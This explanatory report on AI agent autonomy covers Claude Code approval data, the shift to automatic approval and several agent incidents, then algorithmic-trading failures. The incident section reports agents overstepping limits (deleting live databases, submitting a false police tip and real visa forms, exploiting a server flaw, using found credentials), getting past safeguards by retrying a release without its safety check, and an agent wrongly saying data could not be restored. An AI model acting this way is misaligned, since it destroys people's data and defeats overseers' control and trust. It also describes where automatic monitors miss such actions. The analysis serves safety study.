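Surveys rely on what people say about their agents. Anthropic can also observe how people use Claude Code, its coding agent, and has published two analyses. One of them, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), covers a period when Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, but let them switch to automatic approval of all actions. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

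Claude Code's longest runs also grew longer. Anthropic measured how long it worked after each prompt before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The longest 0.1% of runs lasted at least about 25 minutes in early October 2025 and at least 45 minutes in January 2026. The typical run stayed at about 45 seconds. The increase was steady and did not jump when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks that growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed to it. After mid-January, the longest runs became somewhat shorter while the number of users doubled.

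One interpretation is that people supervise less as they get used to the agent, as the drivers in the IIHS studies did. Anthropic prefers the interpretation that experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch the work, stepping in when something goes wrong. More experienced users interrupted Claude Code in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. Relying on the agent more is also reasonable if it fails less, and among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

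The reasons for the interruptions make them less reassuring. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical information or corrections. In another 17% of cases, the agent was slow, had got stuck or was doing too much. Anthropic's incomplete list of common reasons doesn't include stopping a dangerous action. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder work. The data are consistent with a change in how users supervise agents, but they don't show that the new style catches as many harmful actions as the old one.

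Interrupting is also a weaker safeguard than approving if the action can't be undone. A user who notices that an email has gone to the wrong customer is too late to stop it. Anthropic estimated how common such actions are by sampling 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as opening a file or sending a message) from agents that other companies had built on its models. About 0.8% of them, or 8,000, appeared irreversible. The share of jobs that include an irreversible action can be much higher, because one job can involve many actions. If an agent's job is to read 40 documents and then email a customer, every job includes an irreversible action, even though only 2.4% of the agent's actions are irreversible.

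In the same sample, 73% of tool calls appeared to involve a person in some way. This share is probably too high, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes counted human involvement where there was none. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. Approving every step takes longer when a task has more steps, so people tend to supervise less on the tasks where the agent makes the most decisions.

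The February analysis also covers only one developer's models, and nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering, where people can test the results. Anthropic notes that trust may grow more slowly in law, medicine or finance, where checking the work takes more effort. The rise from 20% to 40% with experience may not reflect changes in individual users, because people who reach 750 sessions may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

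The second analysis, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), shows what people used Claude Code for in about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026.

| Main purpose of the session | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing broken code | 33% | 19% |
| Operating software, such as deploying or configuring it | 14% | 21% |
| Writing documents or analysing data | about 10% | about 20% |

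A tool for writing code had thus taken on a good deal of other work within seven months. Operating software matters most for safety because a mistake in the configuration of a live system may take effect at once, while draft code can be reviewed first. The figures don't show how much of the change came from existing users giving the agent new kinds of work and how much came from new users bringing different work. Only the former would be scope creep, and only if nobody had reconsidered the risks.

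People still made about 70% of the decisions on what to do, while Claude made about 80% of those on how to do it. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes to more than 100. Anthropic also found that Claude took 12 actions per prompt for experts in the subject and five for novices. So the users with the longest runs tend to be those best able to judge the result, which favours the more optimistic interpretation of the February data.

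### From asking the user to asking an automatic check

Most people keep a product's default settings, so the developer's choice of default matters more than the range of options. Between March and October 2026, Anthropic changed the default in most of its products from human approval to automatic approval.

| Date | Product | Treatment of the agent's actions |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | OpenAI's Codex | No network access by default, and changes usually only in the current project; a policy sets when the agent must ask |
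| March 2026 | Claude Code | Asks before every file change and command; an automatic check is available as a preview |
| May to June 2026 | Codex | Automatic review is available but off by default |
| August 2026 | Claude Code on individual and team plans | The automatic check becomes the default |
| Late October 2026 | Most other Claude apps on these plans | The automatic check becomes the default |

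Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the March announcement of the automatic check, called the existing default "purposefully conservative". But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of the prompts. It described "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. By August, the acceptance rate Anthropic reported was 97%.

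A high acceptance rate alone doesn't prove that people have stopped reading an agent's requests, because a careful user would also accept 97% of them if 97% were harmless. *Let the Agent Do It?*, published in October, reports that no earlier study had looked at how developers decide on individual requests from coding agents.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which an outside firm gave coding work to 1,053 paid testers and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers in a test environment had less to lose than developers protecting their own files, so developers may refuse more often in real work. The decline during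 a session is harder to explain by the lower stakes.

A quarter of interactive sessions also started with the approval prompts switched off, and about half of the users who ran Claude Code from the command line had written rules that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules were so broad that they allowed nearly anything. Approval was still the default, but it had already failed the second test of stability because users removed it when it slowed them down.

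Whether the new default made people safer depends on what they did before. It adds protection for someone who had switched the prompts off. Anthropic concedes that it is "arguably a regression" for someone who had read every request carefully, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Users look more closely at plans than at individual permission requests, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval and 3% of the requests. This suggests that a few approval steps at important points may last longer than a prompt before every action.

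Anthropic relaxed this limit deliberately. It spent months testing the change and published its reasons, so this isn't scope creep in the usual sense. However, it compared the automatic check with what typical users did after approval fatigue had set in. The check could therefore be safer than approval by fatigued users but still less safe than the careful approval the limit was meant to ensure.

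If the invoice company had relied on its supplier's default, the change could have let its agent act without approval, without anyone at the company deciding to allow it. Administrators could prevent this by fixing the setting for the whole organisation, and Anthropic at first kept its enterprise customers on the old default so that they could review the change. A company that wants to keep an approval step should therefore set it explicitly, even if it is already the default.

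OpenAI moved in a similar direction for its own staff. By May 2026, according to OpenAI (2026), an automatic reviewer could approve low-risk requests from Codex to go beyond its permitted area. Staff still could not override the technical limits on where the agent could write, and the agent needed approval before it contacted an unfamiliar website.

The same permission can also work differently in related products. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked before every action covered by a permission. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, offered no way to set such permissions and opened Gmail without asking. Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, gave users no way within the app to withdraw an old session's access to a folder. Access tends to accumulate when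 people can grant it but not easily withdraw it, whatever the default for new requests.

### Savings, rivals and calls for a slowdown

Companies that adopted automatic approval mostly say they wanted to save time. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic argues to customers that reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck once agents work for hours or several run in parallel. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, lets research agents work overnight and reviews the results in the morning. Anthropic reports that, among business customers, people who chose to use the automatic check submitted about 25% more code changes than people who didn't, though some of the difference may be due to who chose it. SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, described the March launch as part of a wider trend towards agents that act without approval to increase productivity.

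The payroll company Gusto gave a safety-related reason. Its engineers were so tired of permission requests that they were starting to bypass the checks entirely, and it hoped that an automatic check, though less strict, would stop this.

None of the four customers in Anthropic's August announcement said it had relaxed its limits because a rival had done so. In terms of the two-firm game, they described their own savings rather than business taken from a competitor. The IBM developers likewise spoke of deadlines, costs and clients. Competition could still matter, because Anthropic chose these customers to promote its product and companies may not admit to following a rival. But the evidence for pressure from within the firm is more direct.

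Competition between developers is easier to see, and it doesn't always favour looser limits. In its August announcement, Anthropic compared its models with OpenAI's, using prompt injection tests it commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs. No attack succeeded against three Claude models with the automatic check on, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's equivalent. OpenAI updated its product soon afterwards, which could change the result. Still, a developer advertises such figures only if it expects buyers to care about them. But both companies were competing to make agents safe with fewer human approvals, and neither used the comparison to argue for keeping agents to routine tasks.

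Examples of companies narrowing what agents may do are more modest. Besides the IBM developer who returned to a predefined workflow, one company in the study by Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues avoided using AI to generate code for embedded devices because the code was too hard to review and debug. Another tested code-review agents but didn't add them to its normal work. These companies limited their use of agents because they couldn't verify the output, and two of the three had never given the agent the wider task. The examples are weak evidence that companies will give up a profitable use they have come to depend on.

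The most prominent call for restraint concerns how AI models are developed rather than which tasks agents perform. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that commercial incentives could drive "a race to the bottom". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He also rejects not building AI at all, because this would forgo its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation alongside voluntary steps by Anthropic. His call for a law that also applies to Anthropic's rivals suggests that he doesn't think one company's restraint is enough.

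Amodei also has a commercial interest in the outcome. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a race for market share and investment is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. A general slowdown could help the leading company stay ahead. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk also responded favourably to the September proposal, which suggests that rivals saw some advantage in a shared limit, although supporting a proposal is much easier than carrying it out. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend automatic approval to most of its apps. That is consistent with Amodei's position if the automatic check is safer than approval by tired users. It also shows that a company can call for slower AI progress while giving the agents it already sells more independence.

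## Incidents involving agents on routine jobs

Usage data show how much freedom people give their agents, but not what happens when a job goes wrong. The main evidence on that comes from reports by AI companies, the people affected and the press. The incidents described here are from 2025 and 2026. Nobody was attacking the agent in any of them, and most of the assigned jobs were ordinary.

### The Philadelphia homicide tip

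Late on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. The model was taking part in an automated test, where its job was to think up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of the pages described the murder and had a form for tips from the public.

An Anthropic model's instructions prohibited logins, new accounts, purchases, entering personal data and any destructive submission, according to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026), as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The instructions did not prohibit submitting forms in general.

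Haiku wrote that it might have information about the case and that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page contained no description of a perpetrator, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

The police website marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. Officials did not explain why, and a tip with a name and a phone number might have got through. Anthropic found the incident on 28 September, 72 days later. It shut down the testing process and added a validation step for future tests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic told the police in early October, and they called the delay "unacceptable".

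The incident happened because nobody had written a rule against submitting this form. Submitting a form is harmless on most websites, and whoever wrote the instructions had listed the dangers they could foresee. They banned destructive submissions, but a false tip doesn't destroy anything. A person trying out web forms would have known to leave this one alone, so the missing rule is another implied term, like avoiding the vase in the robot's path. Anthropic believes the model was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. If so, a safeguard that looks for bad intentions would not have caught the submission.

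The case is weaker evidence against task restrictions than it may seem, because the job met only half of the definition of a routine task. It was repetitive, but the pages were random, so nobody could specify in advance what the agent would find on them. An invoice agent deals with a much narrower range of situations, but its instructions can have the same kind of gap. If they forbid payments to new accounts but don't mention letters to suppliers, the agent might answer a complaint by inventing a delivery date.

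### "Clean up old branches"

Other agents had a clear enough job but misjudged its scope. Anthropic keeps an internal log of misbehaviour by agents and has published some examples in adapted form. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate version of a project's code, and programmers keep some branches on their own computers and others on a shared server. The agent listed the shared branches, selected those whose names fitted a pattern and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic points out that the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. AutoElicit provoked similar mistakes with generated requests, but this request came from someone doing ordinary work.

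Another user said "cancel my job". The agent searched the jobs on a shared computer cluster, chose the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. This real incident resembles the test in which an agent had to update the phone number of one of three clients called John.

A mistake about scope can also destroy live data. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, describes a case from July 2026 in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's live database for a test database and destroyed it. The title quotes the agent's prompt admission that the database was gone and that it was to blame. This was better than concealing the mistake, but it came after the data was destroyed, and backups restored only part of it.

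Anthropic distinguishes honest mistakes, in which an agent misjudges what its action will affect, from *overeager* behaviour, in which it understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve. It's often hard to tell which happened, but an employer can act without knowing, because a block on deleting shared branches prevents such deletions in either case.

### Access the job did not need

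In July 2025 an agent broke a limit much stricter than a list of routine tasks. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. He declared a freeze, which barred the agent from changing anything without his permission. According to his public posts, the agent nevertheless deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, and told him that he couldn't restore it. He was in fact able to recover the data by returning the database to an earlier state. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

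Building an app isn't a routine task, so an employer who allowed only routine work might never have assigned it. But a freeze permits no changes at all, so no task list could be stricter. The freeze failed because it existed only in the instructions. The agent still had the access rights to delete the database, and Masad's remedy addressed those rights.

The startup PocketOS had a similar loss in April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote that an agent had erased three months of customer data in nine seconds. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that the agent was working through a routine task when it found an access key in the company's code. It used the key to reach the live database and deleted it, along with the backups. Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*, reports that Crane blamed suppliers including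 Cursor, which makes the coding tool, while many people online blamed Crane.

Even a user who is watching the work can't step in within nine seconds. The case also shows that checking the access an owner meant to give isn't enough, because in practice an agent's permissions include every key it can find and use. If the invoice company's IT department once saved a password for the supplier database in a shared folder that the agent can read, the agent can change bank details even if its own account doesn't allow it.

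### When something blocks the task

The most common pattern in the incidents Anthropic disclosed in October was what it calls "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping". In one group of cases, an AI model submitted 20 US visa applications through the State Department's website during tests, one in May 2026 and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). Cross's *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (2026) adds that the applications were incomplete and that the agents filed them after practice environments failed to load. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, apparently refers to the same cases when it describes a model that submitted forms to a government website instead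 of stopping before submission.

The harm was small because the State Department had not processed any of the 20 applications when the error was discovered. It is more worrying that the first application came in May and the other 19 about three months later, which suggests that nobody had noticed the first case or that nobody had fixed its cause.

Bot Mutiny describes two other cases, in which the jobs weren't strictly routine but had nothing to do with breaking into systems. During a researcher's statistics project, Claude Mythos 5 used an access code from a state agency's public dashboard to query a database without paying the required fee. Claude Mythos Preview couldn't reach a university's online tool that it needed for a scientific analysis, so it exploited a security flaw and ran commands on the university's server.

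Anthropic's internal log includes examples of the same pattern in more everyday work. One agent searched settings files for other credentials after a system rejected its login. Another agent was releasing software when an automatic safety check failed, so it retried the release with an option that skips the check.

Developers can't simply train persistence out of agents, because it is also the reason companies buy them. An invoice agent also works around an obstacle when it searches the mailbox for a purchase order number missing from a bill. That search is acceptable because the company has allowed the agent to read the mailbox for this purpose. To tell acceptable persistence from unacceptable persistence, an agent has to know what its owner has authorised, which the owner may never have specified.

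Automatic checks also have trouble with this question. The check that Anthropic built for Claude Code treats anything the agent decides on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. It doesn't read the agent's explanations, so they can't influence the result. Even so, it let through 17% of 52 real overeager actions by Claude. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as consent. A request to tidy up a proposed code change, for instance, doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

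One part of the design addresses persistence without judging consent. After the check has blocked an agent three times in a row, or 20 times in total, the software stops the agent and calls in the user, or ends the session if no user is present. An invoice company could similarly send a bill to a clerk after a set number of failed attempts. Such a limit doesn't help if the first workaround succeeds, as it apparently did at PocketOS.

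### Which limits would have helped

The table gives a judgement, based on the published accounts, of whether a stricter list of tasks or narrower permissions would have prevented each incident. Some incidents have more than one cause.

| Case | Main cause | Stricter task list | Narrower permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| False homicide tip | A prohibition nobody wrote | Yes, if it named the allowed sites and actions | Yes, if the agent could not submit forms |
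| Deleted branches | Misread scope | Only if it specified local branches | Yes, with no right to delete shared branches |
| Opus 5 and the live database | Misread scope | Probably not | Yes, with access only to a test database |
| Replit | Permissions wider than the task | No, since the freeze already forbade all changes | Yes, with a separate live database |
| PocketOS | Permissions wider than the task | No, if the task was routine as reported | Yes, if the key was out of reach or could not delete data |
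| Visa applications | Persistence after an obstacle | Probably not | Yes, with access only to the practice site |

A stricter task list would clearly have helped only in the Philadelphia case, and even there its form matters. The test's instructions listed prohibited actions, so anything their writers had overlooked was allowed. A list of permitted actions would have closed that gap, but it would also block harmless actions nobody thought of, and each blocked action adds to the pressure to extend the list.

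In the other five cases, the agent took the harmful step while doing work its owner had assigned, or after its owner had told it to change nothing. A narrower job description would have done little to prevent the harm as long as the agent could still delete the data or reach the live website. These cases support the view that a task restriction prevents serious harm mainly by making it possible to narrow the agent's permissions, and that it protects much less if nobody does.

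The companies' responses fit this view. Anthropic cut its internal evaluations off from the live internet until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also began moving its internal agents to centrally managed systems with stronger containment and changing its training, though it acknowledged that training alone isn't yet enough. Anthropic reports that its new tools blocked all the described cases in tests. This check is necessary, but tools that block last summer's incidents may not block new kinds of incidents.

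Restricting permissions isn't a new idea. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, puts *least privilege* first among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Under this principle, an agent gets only the access its task requires. The statement also observes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and it calls for stronger incentives to use them. The PocketOS case is an example, since companies knew long before AI agents that they should keep powerful keys out of their code and backups out of reach of the main system.

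These incidents also provide some evidence on whether limits last. Replit and Anthropic both tightened permissions after an embarrassing failure became known, so limits don't always loosen over time. But both companies acted only after the harm, and Anthropic described its internet cut-off as temporary.

### What goes uncounted

Nobody can calculate from such cases how often routine jobs go wrong. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. If agents had completed a billion jobs over the same period, 188 harmful ones would be about one in 5.3 million. If, in addition, only one harmful case in a thousand had become public, the rate would be about one in 5,300. The rate assumed earlier for the invoice agent, one in 50,000, lies between the two. Cyera sells products for securing agents, so it has a reason to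 look hard for such cases.

Dramatic losses are more likely to reach the public than small errors such as a misfiled invoice. Tom's Hardware, for example, published *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. Most of the cases here involve Claude models. Programmers use Claude widely and Anthropic publishes reports on its own incidents, both of which raise the number of known cases, so this doesn't mean that Claude causes more accidents than its competitors.

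Even a developer that searches its own records can miss serious incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns tests, rather than routine jobs, in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems because a testing environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August it discovered that the scan had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. Few companies that use agents keep or search records on that scale. Bot Mutiny reports that Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed Anthropic's October disclosures but said they showed the need for independent verification.

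Reporting rules could improve the data. After the visa applications and the false tip, the White House demanded that AI companies report such incidents, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Model Triggers White House Crackdown After Filing 20 Visas* (2026). More reporting will probably raise the number of known cases even if agents become safer, so a higher count next year won't by itself mean that agents cause more harm.

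Gaps in reporting also affect the comparison between task lists and permissions, probably making permissions look like a more complete remedy than they are. A deleted database is obvious within minutes, and the remedy is usually to remove the agent's right to delete it. But an invoice agent that pays a forged bill is using a permission its job requires, and the payment looks like any other. Narrower permissions could limit the size of that payment but not prevent it. Such errors are the least likely to appear in collections of incidents.

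## The history of algorithmic trading

Companies haven't used AI agents long enough to show what happens to limits on them over decades. Financial markets have a longer record, because they began handing routine work to software in the 1970s. *Algorithmic trading* means using computer programs to automate the buying and selling of shares and other securities. The first programs only passed on orders, but some now choose every trade. Regulators have reconstructed several of the worst failures almost minute by minute.

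### From passing on orders to choosing them

In 1976 the New York Stock Exchange gave its members an electronic execution system, the first according to Institutional Investor's *Algo vs. Algo*. The exchange wanted to relieve its specialists, the dealers who ran the market in each share. A person decided what to buy or sell, and the system only passed on the order.

Investors took the next steps toward automation, largely to save money. Kirilenko and Lo (2013), in *Moore's Law versus Murphy's Law*, list index funds, arbitrage and the push for lower trading costs among the developments behind algorithmic trading. An index fund holds all the shares in an index, so its managers often need to trade hundreds of them together. Arbitrageurs also need to do this when the price of an index futures contract drifts away from the prices of the shares. Both could use *program trading*, in which people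 still chose the basket of orders but a computer sent them all out at once.

Large investors then let software choose the timing. A pension fund that offers a million shares at once pushes down the price it receives, so an *execution algorithm* splits the order into small pieces and spreads them out over time. It may also choose where to send each piece, which became more important as trading spread across competing venues. The New York Stock Exchange handled 79% of trading in its own listed shares in 2005 and 25% in 2009.

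In *high-frequency trading*, specialised firms let software make the remaining decisions. In 2012, a working group at the US futures regulator defined it as including algorithms that decide on and execute each transaction "without human direction" (Miller and Shorter, *High Frequency Trading*, 2016). The firms did this for profit, since a tiny gain per trade adds up over thousands of trades a day.

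| Period | Market | Automated share |
|---|---|---|
| About 2010 | NASDAQ | About two-thirds of trading by value was high-frequency |
| 2012 to 2014 | US currency futures | Nearly 80% of volume had an algorithm on at least one side |
| 2012 to 2014 | US agricultural futures | 38% of volume had an algorithm on at least one side |
| About 2015 | US shares | About 55% of volume was high-frequency |
| About 2015 | European shares | About 40% of volume was high-frequency |
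| 2023 | Dutch capital markets | 74% of transactions were algorithmic |

The first figure comes from Scholtus, van Dijk and Frijns, the last from the Dutch markets regulator, the AFM (2023), and the rest from Miller and Shorter. The figures measure different things, so they don't form a growth curve. If algorithms and people traded with each other at random, algorithms would need to place only about 55% of the orders to be on at least one side of 80% of trades.

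An exchange, fund managers and trading firms took these steps separately, and nobody had to approve the overall shift from software that passed on orders to software that chose them. Kirilenko and Lo point out that the main US law on exchanges dates from 1934. By 2016 neither of the two US market regulators had defined high-frequency trading in its rules. The history shows how far automation can spread when nobody tries to confine it. Although it resembles scope creep, it doesn't show firms abandoning a task restriction, because nobody had restricted software to passing on orders as a safety measure.

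The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) concludes that algorithms have improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions, though some types may make periods of stress worse. As the programs expanded, they took over more of the decisions in trading but did not move into other kinds of work, whereas a coding agent can go on to write documents and configure servers.

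### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The best-known failure began with an execution algorithm carrying out an ordinary order. A mutual fund company wanted to protect the shares it held against a fall in the market by selling 75,000 *E-mini* contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are futures whose value follows the S&P 500 index of US shares. The company set its algorithm to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time".

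The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) published their joint findings in September 2010 in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The following times and figures are from those findings, as quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues.

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The algorithm starts selling in an already nervous market |
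| 2:32 to 2:45 | It sells about 35,000 contracts while the price falls rapidly |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, under 1% of the level that morning, and the exchange pauses E-mini trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price stabilises |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | In more than 300 securities, over 20,000 trades take place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 |
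| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back at its earlier price |

The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, which briefly wiped out $1 trillion in market value, as CNNMoney (2010) reported.

Tying sales to volume makes sense on most days because heavy trading usually means that many people want to buy, so a large seller can sell more without moving the price. That afternoon, however, volume stopped being a sign of *liquidity*, the ease of trading at close to the current price. According to the official account, there were too few real buyers, and high-frequency traders bought contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. Suppose 20,000 contracts change hands in a minute, so the algorithm sells 1,800 in the next. If traders pass the same contracts around again, volume doubles to 40,000 and the algorithm sells 3,600, even though no new buyer has appeared.

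Short-term intermediaries could hold only a small number of contracts. Kirilenko and colleagues examined every regular E-mini trade on that day and the three days before it, and found that these traders' combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts. The algorithm sold an average of about 2,700 contracts a minute, enough to fill that capacity in just over two minutes. After that, other buyers had to take the contracts, and they wanted a much lower price.

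The fund company presumably didn't want to sell below a certain price, but its instructions didn't set a minimum. *How Algorithmic Trading Undermines Efficiency in Capital Markets* (2015), by a law professor at Vanderbilt University, argues that such gaps are inevitable because traders have to program their algorithms in advance for markets they can't predict. That is generally true of exceptions, but the company could have set a minimum price without foreseeing the events of 6 May.

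Other programs also behaved as usual. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the relationship between high-frequency traders' buying and the price was the same during the crash as on the previous days, but that it changed for the slower intermediaries, whom they call market makers. A crash can therefore happen while every program follows its specification, because the programs react to one another. A company that tests its AI agent in isolation wouldn't find this kind of failure.

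Analysts still disagree about how much of the crash the selling algorithm caused. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) wrote that there was "no one culprit" and pointed to bad economic news from Europe and liquidity that was already falling. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that the official explanation did not convince everyone in the business. Kirilenko and colleagues list several rival analyses, one of which found abnormal order flow in the hours before the crash. The data company Nanex argued that the fund never submitted orders that would execute immediately, but a later study found that about half of its orders were market orders, which do. That study also suggests that the usual link between the prices of the futures and a matching share fund may have broken down.

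The regulators based part of their account on an early version of the research by Kirilenko and colleagues, so the agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it seems. A human broker who sold 75,000 contracts that afternoon might also have moved the market sharply. But a broker would probably have stopped to ask the client before selling regardless of price, and the algorithm had no instruction to ask.

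### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a failure in software that did an even simpler job. The firm handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. Its order router took each customer's order and sent smaller "child" orders to the market until it had bought or sold the right number of shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings, traces the failure back nine years.

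In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. In 2005 it moved the part of the program that signalled to Power Peg that an order was complete, without retesting Power Peg. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors. The new code reused a marker that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers when copying the new code, and no written procedure required anyone to check.

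On 1 August the seven updated servers worked correctly. On the eighth server, the marker switched on Power Peg, whose check for when to stop no longer worked. The router sent out millions of child orders from 212 customer orders. In about 45 minutes Knight made over four million trades in 154 stocks and built up roughly $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. Its staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven working servers, which then began to run Power Peg as well.

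Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled", but they didn't generally read messages of that type. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the router wasn't linked to that limit. The monitoring tool relied on someone watching it, didn't display account limits, and lagged when trading was heavy.

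A stricter list of tasks would hardly have helped, because the router was doing the one job Knight had given it. It needed a limit that stopped orders automatically. The old code was also a hidden ability that nobody had meant to leave accessible, like the access key that the agent at PocketOS found.

Knight had already had a milder warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to produce real price quotes and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but it didn't ask whether its other systems could also send wrong orders. The SEC criticised Knight for taking measures that would prevent only an exact repetition of the error.

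### Citigroup, May 2022

A decade later, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. According to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units, each worth about $7,700, instead of the field for their value.

The trader did check the total, but a data feed was down, so the software multiplied the quantity by −1 instead of by the price. The field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. A single pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling, and the trader overrode every warning that could be overridden. The trader then clicked "OK" in a final window that showed the value of the remaining order as about $196 billion.

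| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Order as entered | $444 billion |
| Left after limits the trader could not override | $196 billion |
| Accepted by the trading algorithm | $189 billion |
| Still free to trade after automatic suspensions | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

Automatic controls thus stopped about 94% of the value. The execution algorithm reduced the damage further because its schedule spread the sales over the whole day. After about eleven minutes, the trader noticed an unexpected position on another screen. Cancelling the order took several attempts and another three minutes. By then a broad index of European shares had fallen just over 4% from its previous close. Citigroup lost $48 million.

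The people assigned to monitor the trades did worse than the software. Because of staff leave, the usual team had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the mistake. That desk didn't act on 284 alerts about large orders. Another team's system filtered out most of the relevant alerts, and that team sent its first email about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled. Studies of supervision would predict these weaknesses. But a person also ended the incident, helped by a screen that showed the result of the trades rather than another request for confirmation.

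Citigroup had loosened one of its limits in the way Rasmussen describes. The control suspended trading in a share when its price moved too far from its level at the start of the order. In March 2020 Citigroup raised the threshold from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made markets volatile. The change was reasonable at the time, but nobody reviewed it until after the incident, more than two years later. The FCA found that the old threshold would have suspended more orders.

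Citigroup also did not apply a limit on the total value of the basket, which would have cancelled the whole order, even though its New York desk had used such a limit since 2013. Knight had an automatic shutdown for some strategies of one trading group, but not for its router. Both firms therefore knew how to build the safeguard they needed but hadn't applied it everywhere.

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) adds that the UK banking supervisor had repeatedly criticised Citigroup's trading controls since 2018. The bank's own auditors had also found weaknesses, most of which the bank had fixed. Within two weeks of the incident, Citigroup returned the price threshold to 5% and gave the London desk a basket limit of $4 billion. That limit is still almost 70 times what the trader intended to sell, so it would not block an order ten times too large.

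### The race for speed

Competition is a common explanation for the growth of algorithmic trading. Miller and Shorter give an example of how it rewards speed. A share costs $20.01 on every exchange until sudden buying raises the price on Nasdaq. The first firm to react can buy at $20.01 elsewhere and sell at $20.03 on Nasdaq. A firm that reacts a moment later misses the profit because the prices have already evened out.

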